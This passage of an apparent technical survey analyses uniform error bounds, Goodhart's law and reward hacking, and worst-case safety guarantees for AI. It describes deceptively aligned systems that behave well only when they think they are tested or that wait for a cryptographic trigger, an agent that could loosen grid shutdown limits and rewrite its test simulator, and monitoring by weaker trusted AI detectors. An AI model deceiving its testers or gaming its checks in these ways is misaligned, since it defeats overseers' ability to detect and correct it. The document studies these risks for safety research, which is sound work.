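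Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds every result. In exact arithmetic, the three-unit spike is zero to the right of its base because the three terms cancel. Single precision stores each of the three thresholds near 0.7 with an error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. The network multiplies these errors by 2,000 or 4,000, so its output can be off by about 0.0002 where it should be zero. If the proven error bound is below ε by less than this amount, the running network's error may exceed ε.

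One remedy is to bound the rounding errors separately and add them to the certified error. Another is to verify the network with its actual number format, but this can be even harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that verifying quantized networks, which use numbers with few bits, is PSPACE-hard when the conditions refer to individual bits. Researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

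## What the bound guarantees when the model is used to decide

People often use a model to choose between options. An engineer builds the design with the best predicted performance, and a collision-avoidance system gives the advice with the best score. Let X now be the set of options, f(x) the true value of option x, and g(x) the model's score for it. If we choose the option with the highest score, our regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the one we chose. A uniform bound on the model's error limits this regret, and the limit does not depend on the number of options.

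### A loss of at most 2ε

Suppose |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every option x. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the option with the highest score. Then

f(x*) ≤ g(x*) + ε ≤ g(x̂) + ε ≤ f(x̂) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the uniform bound, and the middle step holds because no option scores higher than x̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε, however many options are searched. If the search stops early, at an option whose score is within η of the highest, the regret is at most 2ε + η.

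No smaller bound holds in general. With ε = 0.15, suppose option A is worth 1, option B is worth 0.70, and the model scores both at 0.85. Each score is within 0.15 of the true value, but if we break the tie by choosing B, we lose 0.30. If B is worth 0.71 and the model scores it at 0.86, we choose B without a tie and lose 0.29.

The straight-line models of x² can also reach the limit. Suppose that x units of effort, between 0 and 1, bring a benefit of x², and that the net value is the benefit minus the effort, x² − x. The true net value is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and −1/4 at x = 1/2. If we estimate the benefit with the line x − 1/8, the estimated net value is −1/8 for every x, so all levels of effort look equally good. If we then choose x = 1/2, the true net value is 1/4 below its maximum, and this loss is twice the line's uniform error.

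The least-squares line x − 1/6 produces the same tie, because it differs from x − 1/8 only by a constant, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The regret is at most the largest overestimate plus the largest underestimate, which is 1/4 for both lines. The minimax line's smaller uniform error is therefore no advantage here.

If the model's top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the chosen option must be the best one. If the ACAS Xu networks had a uniform certificate, they could give different advice than the table only where the table's scores for the two pieces of advice differ by at most 2ε.

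### Why a small average error gives no such guarantee

Suppose a million options have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. A model is exact for all of them except one, which has a true value of 0 but a score of 1. The model's mean absolute error is one millionth, and its root-mean-square error is 0.001. Choosing the option with the highest score means choosing that one and losing 0.9, the largest possible loss. A model that is off by 0.01 on every option has an average error 10,000 times larger, but choosing with it loses at most 0.02.

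A longer search makes this worse because it is more likely to include the overrated option. A random sample of 1,000 options has a 0.1% chance of including it, and otherwise we find an option worth almost 0.9. The chance rises to 10% with 100,000 options and 100% with a full search.

Testing the model on a thousand random options would also almost certainly miss the bad one. Measuring the true value of the top-scoring option before acting on it would expose the error at once. This takes little effort if only one option is overrated and we can measure it safely. But if a thousand options are overrated, which is still only 0.1% of the total, we might need a thousand measurements.

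The same thing can happen when the model's scores closely follow the true values for typical options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator, such as a language model answering a question, has three possible outputs.

| Output | Initial probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
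| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third output has the highest score but the lowest acceptability, so choosing by score results in a loss of 0.5, even though the correlation between score and acceptability under the initial probabilities is 0.88.

Training a language model to score well does not usually jump straight to the top-scoring output. In a common idealisation, it multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation. For the three outputs, this gives:

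| β | Probability of output 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second output to the first. Stronger optimisation then moves probability to the third. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this rise and fall is common when an agent optimises an imperfect reward.

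A developer who can measure only a limited number of true values therefore has to decide which outputs to measure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a regret bound for this decision. The bound covers any training method that reweights the initial probabilities exponentially, as above. Its method selects measurements by a worst-case analysis over a stated class of reward functions, whereas earlier methods used the model's own uncertainty. In the three-output example, measuring the third output once is enough to fix the choice, but someone who samples from the initial generator needs 50 attempts on average to see that output.

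### When one-sided bounds are enough

The 2ε theorem asks for more accuracy than it uses. We can split the regret exactly into three parts:

regret = [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [g(x*) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)].

For the three outputs, these parts are 0.28, −0.02 and 0.24, which add up to 0.50. The regret is at most 3ε if three conditions hold:

1. The model underrates the best option by at most ε.
2. The chosen option scores at most ε below the best option.
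3. The model overrates the chosen option by at most ε.

If we choose the option with the highest score, the second part is zero or negative, and the bound falls to 2ε. A uniform bound guarantees the other two conditions, but they are much weaker, because they limit the error for only two options and in only one direction for each. In the million-option example, the model could underrate all the other options by any amount without causing a loss. So when we don't know an option's value, it is safer to score it too low than too high, unless it is the best one.

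The conditions are weaker still when each option is a policy, a rule for acting in every situation. Suppose a policy's value is the average reward per step over the situations it leads to. Then the reward model must not, on average, underrate the situations that the best policy visits or overrate the ones that the chosen policy visits, but its errors in situations that neither policy visits don't matter.

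We can also let x* be a human expert's policy instead of the best policy. The same argument then proves that the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the expert's, and it may be better. The first condition becomes easier to check, because the expert's behaviour provides data about the situations that matter. The third condition remains difficult, because choosing the highest-scoring policy tends to lead to situations that the model overrates. One possible procedure is to find the highest-scoring policy, lower the scores of the situations it visits without underrating those the expert visits, and repeat.

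Often we can check the model's error at the chosen option but know nothing about its error at the best one. Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026), in *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, prove that such a check does not by itself limit the regret. In one of their examples, the aim is to minimize the true cost 999x + x² for x between 0 and 1, and the model's estimate of that cost is 1,000 + (x − 1)². The estimate is lowest at x = 1, where it equals the true cost of 1,000. But the true cost at x = 0 is 0, so choosing x = 1 gives a regret of 1,000. Changing the constants can make the regret as large as we like, even though the two functions have the same constant curvature.

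One more number repairs this. Suppose we know that no option can truly cost less than ℓ. Let m be the lowest cost the model predicts for any option, and suppose the search stops within η of it. If the true cost exceeds the larger of ℓ and the predicted cost by at most δ for every option the search might return, then

regret ≤ δ + max(0, m + η − ℓ).

For example, suppose no design can cost less than 100, the lowest predicted cost is 103, and the search chooses a design whose predicted cost is within 1 of that. If every design predicted to cost 104 or less actually costs at most 2 more than predicted, the chosen design costs at most 106, which is within 6 of the best design. This holds regardless of the model's errors on designs predicted to cost more than 104.

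Bounja and colleagues prove that once we also subtract the gap between ℓ and the true minimum, this bound cannot be improved using the same information. Knowing how sharply both functions curve can tighten it. In one numerical case, where the curvature of each is between 1 and 4, the largest possible loss falls from 0.75 to about 0.43.

### Errors over many steps

A model that predicts one step ahead can predict further if we feed its output back in, but the errors build up. Let f give the true next state of a system, with Lipschitz constant L, and let g be within ε of f everywhere. If the predicted state is off by e before a step, the true dynamics can stretch that error to Le, and the model can add up to ε of its own. Starting from an exact state, the error after H steps is therefore at most

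ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or Hε when L = 1. The bound is exact for f(s) = Ls and g(s) = Ls + ε with L > 0, because every new error then points in the same direction. The table gives it as a multiple of ε.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 1.3 × 10⁹ |

To predict ten steps ahead to within 0.1 when L = 1.5, we need a one-step model with ε below 0.0009. The predicted states also have to stay inside the input space, and those for Bemporad's pendulum may not.

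The 2ε theorem still applies to a choice between plans, but with the accumulated error in place of ε. If a plan's value is the final position of a system with L = 1.5, the plan with the best predicted position after ten steps can be up to 227ε worse than the best plan. Measuring the true state after each step and planning again removes the error from the steps already taken, but each new plan still depends on a long prediction.

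The loss grows much more slowly when the model scores actions by their long-term value. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If a model is within ε of Q for every state and action, then taking the top-scoring action loses at most 2ε of future reward at each step, or 2Hε over H steps. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the total loss is at most 0.2, however unstable the system is. But the instability is still reflected in Q, which may be much harder to approximate to within 0.01 than a single step of the dynamics.

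### Knowing that an accurate model exists

The theorem assumes that the learner has the ε-close model. If the learner knows only that such a model exists in some class, the guarantee can be much weaker.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study a learner that tries actions and observes the rewards. The learner is given d numbers, called features, for each state and action. It is also given a guarantee that some weighted sum of the features is within ε of the long-term value for every state and action, but it isn't given the weights.

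Du and colleagues prove that when ε is at least of order √(H/d), the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow exponentially with the number of levels, H. In their hardest case, the states form a binary tree and only one of the final states has a reward. The learner knows everything about the tree except where the reward is. With 21 levels there are about a million final states, and the learner has to try them more or less one by one.

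*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a simpler version with k actions and no sequence of steps. In a space of many dimensions, we can choose k feature vectors of length 1 that are almost perpendicular. If we use the features of action i as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 for action i and between −ε and ε for every other action, so it is within ε of a reward function that is 1 for action i and 0 for the rest.

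Since i could be any action, the features don't help the learner guess which one has the reward. It sees only zeros until it tries that action, which takes (k + 1)/2 attempts on average. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the construction works with 11,053 features, and the learner needs about 500,000 attempts, though it would need none if it were given the weights.

The learner needs far fewer measurements if it accepts a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues measure the rewards of a few well-chosen actions and fit the weights by least squares. The fitted model is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward for every action, so the true reward of its top-scoring action is within twice that distance of the best. With ten features and ε = 0.01, about 50 measurements are enough to find an action within 0.11 of the best, however many actions there are. Choosing with the ε-close model itself would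 guarantee an action within 0.02 of the best.

With 11,053 features and ε = 0.1, the same formula allows a loss of about 30, so the bound is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Features with a uniform error of ε are therefore useful to this learner only if ε is small compared with 1/√d. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) calls the same features good under a different requirement.

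The factor √d comes from the worst case over actions. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if a learner only has to predict the rewards of actions drawn from the same distribution as its data, its mean squared error after n samples is of order d/n + ε². The approximation error ε² is not multiplied by d in this case.

These hard cases have one reward among a vast number of zeros, and many practical problems give a learner more information. Du and colleagues argue that the features are not contrived, because almost any random choice of feature vectors has the same effect on the tree. They conclude that a good representation needs further assumptions, such as how the rewards are distributed.

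### Is Goodhart's law about approximation?

Goodhart's law comes from economics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives its original form, which is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it to control something. People now usually apply the law to proxies, the measures that stand in for what someone wants. In a story often told about colonial India, officials paid for dead snakes to reduce the number of live ones, and people began to breed snakes.

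One view is that the law concerns generalisation, not approximation. By the 2ε theorem, optimising a proxy that is close to the true value everywhere gives a nearly optimal result. So if the result has regret R, the proxy must be off by at least R/2 at some option. The number of dead snakes may have been a fair measure of progress before people bred snakes, but it was not one afterwards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but the proxy becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it was built from.

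The mathematical part of this view is correct, but it matters less in practice than it may seem to, because developers rarely have a uniform bound. They usually know the error on some distribution of data. In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret when the data cover every option. They also proved that for any fixed average error, some data distributions allow a reward model with high regret. They found that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

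In the million-option example, if all the options are equally likely in the data, an average error of 10⁻⁸ means that no option has an error above 0.01, so the regret is at most 0.02. An average error of 10⁻⁶ allows a regret of 0.9.

A different reply is that the proxy needn't be accurate everywhere if its errors are random enough. Suppose that, given the true values, each score has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected regret among n options is then at most

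σ√(2 ln n).

This is 5.3σ for a million options and only 21σ for 10¹⁰⁰. Stronger optimisation therefore does little harm, even though no uniform bound holds. But the errors that cause trouble in practice are seldom like this. In the million-option example, the root-mean-square error is 0.001 and the one large error is 1,000 times that, which a normal distribution would essentially never produce. Errors can also depend on the agent's actions. For example, a walking robot may make one poor step and end up in a position that was not in its model's training data.

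Another option is to limit the optimisation instead of the error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* treats the proxy and true reward functions as vectors and measures how far apart they are by the angle between them. Given an upper limit on this angle, it derives when to stop optimising, based on the worst-case true reward function within the limit. Stopping there can sacrifice true reward if the actual angle is smaller than the limit.

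A small angle guarantees much less than a small uniform error. In the million-option example, the angle between the true values and the scores, after subtracting the average from each, is about 0.2 degrees, yet a full search loses everything. The guarantee therefore depends on stopping the search early enough and on knowing an upper limit for the angle, which may be as hard to establish as an average error.

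### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies are wrong because they omit things that matter, so their errors follow a definite pattern. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose the true value of a state is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32 and is worth 6.64. If we can measure only happiness and maximise that, we get x = 4.25 and y = 0, a state worth 4.25.

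The proxy's error is the omitted term y (beauty), which ranges from 0 to 4.25. By the result on overestimates and underestimates, the regret is therefore at most 4.25, and the actual regret is 2.39. The damage from omitting a feature depends on how far that feature can fall. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would lead to a state worth about −5.7, and the regret would be over 12.

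Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Under a further condition, the true value falls below any given level if the lower limits on the features are low enough. Neth objects that this does not show that optimisation does harm when the limits are fixed. For example, someone who starts at x = y = 2, a state worth 4, gains by maximising happiness alone. He also objects that the condition excludes any true value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail there too.

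In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI systems cannot avoid a gap between the proxy and the goal, because developers cannot write down exactly what they want and training never reaches its stated objective exactly. The existence of a gap does not imply a bad outcome. If the gap is at most ε everywhere, the option that scores highest on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best option. Their argument therefore depends on how often the gap is very large. They cite results showing that, for several families of distributions, optimisation keeps helping when extreme gaps are rarer than extreme true values, and becomes harmful when extreme gaps are common enough.

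Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, because a gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out. They say that nobody can measure these extremes in advance, since the goal has no exact formula. The harmful case therefore can't be confirmed or ruled out. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

The amount of information in an objective offers another way to approach the question. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed objective defined on outcomes. They compare it with two baselines:

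- the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot that falls over and lies still
- the best expected result of a fully capable agent whose objective has nothing to do with the designer's wishes

In the cases they have in mind, the second baseline is much worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Their example is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. A capable agent could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator, which risks a major blackout. An incompetent agent would achieve very little.

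They argue that under certain conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain a prohibitive number of bits of information about the designer's wishes. This is consistent with the 2ε theorem. If the objective were within ε of the designer's true reward for every outcome, the agent's result would be within 2ε of the best possible, and so at most 2ε below the first baseline. If ε is small enough, that result is above the catastrophe threshold, so under their conditions any objective that accurate must contain the prohibitive amount of information.

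The bump argument about model size also shows how many bits an objective can require. If the true reward depends on d quantities and we know only that its Lipschitz constant is 1, an objective within epsilon of it can require 10^d bits for any epsilon below 0.05. For 20 quantities, that is more than ten million terabytes. As with model size, far fewer bits may be enough if the reward has a simple structure that the designer knows. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect objective, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

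## Whether to require the bound at every input

A uniform bound limits how much we can lose by trusting a model, even when an optimiser picks the inputs. But meeting the bound and proving it can need an enormous model, more samples than anyone could collect, or a proof that takes days. Whether to require it depends on how much harm a large error does and on who or what chooses the inputs.

### The argument for the requirement

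Researchers who want worst-case guarantees for AI systems argue roughly as follows:

1. Some errors do harm that nobody can undo.
2. The inputs met in use may differ from the tested ones, because conditions change or because an adversary, an optimiser or the AI system itself selects them.
3. A model can have a low average error on the tested inputs and a large error on others.

Where such harm is possible, then, average accuracy is not enough.

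Some superhuman Go programs lose to weak players, which supports the premise about average error. The premises about harm and inputs hold only in some applications.

The bound is worth requiring at every input only when a single error could cause irreversible harm. Intel could replace its flawed Pentium chips, and most wrong predictions waste only time or money. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

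If people can repair the damage, we can add up the repair costs, and the average cost per use may be all we need to know. If a single failure is unacceptable, the number of uses matters as well. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an AI system may handle many more inputs in deployment than in training. If a system answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion, we should expect about one failure a day. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1% would require a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and confirming that rate by random testing would take about 10¹⁴ tests without a failure.

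The premise about inputs covers several situations that call for different standards. If conditions drift, nobody is choosing inputs because the learned function gets them wrong, so a small average error may be enough as long as no region of inputs becomes much more common than it was in testing. If someone is searching for failures, the standard has to cover every input they can reach. Users who want a language model to misbehave, for example, can search harder than its testers did.

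An AI system could also cause a difference between its behavior in tests and in use. Researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested. Such a system would fail only on inputs it can tell apart from tests, however carefully the testers choose theirs.

Cryptographers give another reason for assuming the worst. They design codes as if every message had an eavesdropper, although most don't, because a code that is safe in that case is also safe in every easier one. This reasoning works only if the hard case can be solved. A learner that assumes nothing about the target cannot guarantee its accuracy away from its samples, so we have to decide what to treat as adversarial. For example, we might let an adversary choose the inputs but still assume a Lipschitz constant for the target.

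The argument shows that average accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that a model has to be within ε of the truth at every input. Some weaker requirement might also prevent the irreversible harm.

### When the true function has no agreed value

The requirement bounds a model's error relative to a true function f, but for many tasks nobody can write f down. Every division problem has a right answer, but people may not agree on a number for how safe a plan is or how good an essay is.

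People may disagree about the right answer. If one careful judge rates a plan at 0.3 and another at 0.9, no model can be within 0.25 of both. We can replace f(x) with a set of acceptable answers and require the model's output to be within ε of at least one of them. A model can then meet the requirement, but the requirement is weakest where the judges disagree most. If any rating from 0.3 to 0.9 is acceptable and ε is 0.25, the model may output anything from 0.05 to 1.15.

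In other cases the true value exists but takes a lot of work to find. Suppose f(x) is the verdict a panel of experts would reach after studying a plan for a week. The panel can't review a billion plans. One proposal is to train a slow, careful model h to imitate the panel, and then prove that a fast model g stays close to h. The slow model never has to run in deployment, so it can use far more computation. But as with the two Lorenz networks, any error in h adds to the proven bound on g. The developer has trained h on a limited number of verdicts and doesn't know its largest error, so they still lack a specification of f against which to verify g.

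Critics also argue that a worst-case proof needs many more queries to the specification than training does, and that the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex. This is probably true when the tolerance is tight. But a property that the model satisfies by a wide margin can be much easier to prove, since a grid check then needs far fewer points.

A more promising reply is that a developer could forbid only disastrous plans, since people who can't agree on the best plan may still agree that certain plans would be disastrous. The developer would still need a *catastrophe detector*, a procedure that examines an output and decides whether it is disastrous. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a trusted, weaker AI system as the detector. The weaker system would get more time than the stronger one, could question it about each part of a plan, and would flag whatever it did not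 understand.

Such a detector might miss a harmful plan that the stronger system finds and the weaker one can't recognise, and it might raise false alarms about harmless plans. The center's researchers acknowledge that they do not yet know how to build a detector good enough for their purpose. They give the estimation problem higher priority because they think it is harder than finding a useful specification of catastrophe.

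### Uneven harm, unused inputs and cost

A single tolerance also treats harmless and disastrous errors alike. If a model calculates drug doses, a dose 5 mg too low may be harmless, while one 5 mg too high may be fatal. To be safe everywhere, ε must be small enough for the most dangerous case, so the developer has to make the model more accurate than the other cases need. Alternatives are to let the tolerance vary with the input, set separate limits for errors in each direction, or limit the harm an output does rather than its distance from the truth. All of these assume that someone knows where errors are dangerous, because a limit that is too loose there won't prevent harm.

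Another objection is that most possible inputs never occur. Nearly all possible greyscale images look like static, and a model that is accurate on all of them wastes most of its capacity. We can choose a smaller X, but then something has to keep other inputs out while the model is in use. This is easy if X is a range of temperatures, because we can check whether each input falls within it. If X is "real photographs", no written definition exists, and a trained detector makes mistakes of its own. An adversary may also supply inputs that never occur naturally. So it is reasonable to shrink X only as far as we can enforce its boundary.

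The objection that the requirement sacrifices too much is the hardest to assess in general. The provably robust image classifiers of Hwang and colleagues were much less accurate than ordinary networks, and a guarantee has no value if nobody would use the classifier. The 2ε theorem is also uninformative if 2ε is larger than the differences between the options.

Whether the guarantee is worth its price depends on how often the model would fail without it. Suppose each failure costs $10 million and a system runs 100 billion times. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per run, we should expect 100 failures and a loss of $1 billion. If the rate is 10⁻¹⁵, the expected loss is $1,000. A billion random tests without a failure would be unsurprising at either rate, so a developer can't use ordinary testing to decide whether to spend $100 million on a guarantee.

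### What weaker requirements promise

Several requirements fall between average accuracy and a uniform bound. Here e(x) is the error |f(x) − g(x)|, and P is the distribution of inputs.

A **conformal interval** is a range around the model's output that contains the true value with a stated probability. To construct one, we measure the model's errors on examples held out of training. With 99 held-out examples and a target of 95%, we take the 95th smallest error, q, and report g(x) ± q. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is at most q with probability at least 95%. This works even for a bad model, but the interval will be wide. The 95% is an average over inputs, so the interval may always miss the true value for some rare kind of input.

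A **guarantee for one given test distribution** bounds the average error on inputs that may differ from the training inputs. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the test distribution. It may reject the task if the inputs have changed too much. If it accepts, it returns a model for which, with high probability,

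root-mean-square error in testing ≤ a + b + ε.

a is the smallest training error of any network in the class, and b is the smallest sum of training and test error for a single network in the class. If the inputs have not changed, the learner must accept with high probability, so it can't satisfy the definition by always rejecting. The learner has no test labels, so it can't measure b. If the labels follow a different rule in testing, b may be large, and the guarantee is then weak even if the learner accepts.

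The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues depends on polynomials that are within a small tolerance of the network at every point of a ball. This uniform bound holds there whatever the test distribution is. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and for training distributions that meet certain conditions, the method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and with 1/ε.

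A **quantile bound** requires P(e(x) > ε) ≤ q, so the error exceeds ε on at most a fraction q of inputs. A **bound on the probability of a large error** has the same form but uses a higher threshold and a much smaller fraction. It allows frequent small errors but almost no large ones.

A **bound on a restricted input space** still requires the learned function to be within epsilon of the true function, but only on a smaller set of inputs. A **ban on unacceptable outputs** covers every input but forbids only certain outputs, so it needs only a list or test of unacceptable outputs, not the true function.

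The target in the table is x² for x between 0 and 1, with all inputs equally likely. Each model meets the requirement in its own row but fails the one in the next row.

| Requirement | Model that meets it | Why it fails the next requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% conformal interval | 0.4 too high everywhere, with interval ±0.4 | Its root-mean-square error is 0.4 |
| Root-mean-square error at most 0.15 on the test distribution | 0.5 too high from 0.5 to 0.55, exact elsewhere | 5% of inputs have an error above 0.15 |
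| Error at most 0.15 on 99% of inputs | 1 too high from 0.5 to 0.505, exact elsewhere | One input in 200 has an error above 0.5 |
| Error above 0.5 on at most one input in a million | 1 too high on an interval of length 10⁻⁷ near 0.5, exact elsewhere | It is off by 1 at inputs between 0 and 0.9 |
| Error at most 0.15 at every input from 0 to 0.9 | Exact up to 0.9, with output 5 beyond | It outputs 5 |
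| No output above 2 at any input | 1/2 everywhere | It is off by 1/2 at 0 and at 1 |
| Error at most 0.15 at every input | x − 1/8 | |

The line x − 1/8 meets every requirement in the table, as does any other model within 0.15 of x² everywhere.

The conformal, test-distribution, quantile and large-error requirements all depend on the distribution of inputs. If an optimiser seeks out the interval of length 10⁻⁷, the model's one-in-a-million guarantee gives no protection. A limited shift in the distribution only weakens the guarantee, as it does for a bound on average error. The restricted bound and the ban hold under any change in the distribution, as long as the inputs stay in the region they cover.

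The model that always outputs 1/2 shows that a ban alone does not make a model useful. A developer can require both a ban at every input and a low average error on typical inputs. This combination fits the argument from irreversible harm better than a uniform tolerance does, because it requires worst-case protection only against errors that nobody can undo. It does not protect someone who chooses the top-scoring option among many, since the model may overrate a poor option without producing a forbidden output.

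### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If developers can't prove that a network never produces a forbidden output, they could try to estimate how often it does. The Alignment Research Center proposes to make this estimate from the network's internal workings, without first finding an input that causes a failure.

Let M(x) be the system's output on input x, and C(M(x)) be 1 if the catastrophe detector classifies that output as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from a distribution D. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause failures and train the system on those they find. If the testers find none, they don't know whether failures are impossible or just rare.

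*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example of how knowing the network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate the three separate probabilities with a few million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

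The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same rare feature of the input triggers all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Finding out which case applies is hard, and for a large network it may require an explanation too complex for any human to read. The center's researchers therefore want an algorithm to find and use the explanation.

Estimating the probability of a failure can be easier than finding an input that causes one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability that a random input produces it.

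The proposal is also meant to expose deceptive systems. A deceptively aligned system would constantly have to judge whether it was being tested, and it would probably make an occasional mistake. Testers might never see one, but the system's estimated failure rate could still be higher than a harmless system's. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate, because a harmless system would almost never cause something as complicated as a catastrophe by accident.

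A simple method is to approximate the values in one layer of the network by a normal distribution, calculate the means and covariances this implies for the next layer, and continue to the output. The Alignment Research Center regards such layer-by-layer methods as fundamentally flawed because they discard information about how the network computed each value. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

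Accurate estimation is also NP-hard in general. The center's researchers hope, but have not proved, that they can avoid the hardest cases by using the information that went into training the network, since training had to find whatever structure the network has.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the distribution D. A deceptive system could wait for a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might publish later. If D gives that input almost no probability, the estimate will be close to zero even though the system is dangerous. A guarantee that held at every input in a space containing the signal would cover this case.

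### Published results and the position in 2026

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. Each "failure" was the harmless event of the model rating a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. For eight kinds of random input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

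Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. Another method used the network's internal values just before the output. It split each set of values into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones.

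Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling. This was a mixed result for the center's proposal, because importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure. The tests also used only inputs with independently drawn tokens and single-token outputs, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

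Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models again and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how we score the estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which someone with a real system could not do.

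Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with internal values typical of the inputs, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. This method was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Recombination tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, and it did better when underestimates counted more. On Wu and Hilton's original measure, for example, an estimate ten times too low incurs a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high incurs a penalty of 1.4. A developer guarding against disasters may prefer recombination, even though it would raise more false alarms.

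The Alignment Research Center had meanwhile moved to simpler networks and a more specific goal. Its researchers conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a method that reasons from the network's structure can always match random sampling for the same computing time. They call this the matching sampling principle. They expect that, if it is true, such methods will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

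In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported success for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They track the cumulants of each layer's values, which are numbers that describe a distribution, starting with its means and covariances and then measuring how far it departs from a normal distribution. For networks of fixed depth with n units per layer and polynomial activations, they prove that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling.

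They also tested the method on rare events, in networks with 256 units per layer where an output above a threshold counts as a failure. The method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero once the failure probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it did better than the alternatives down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

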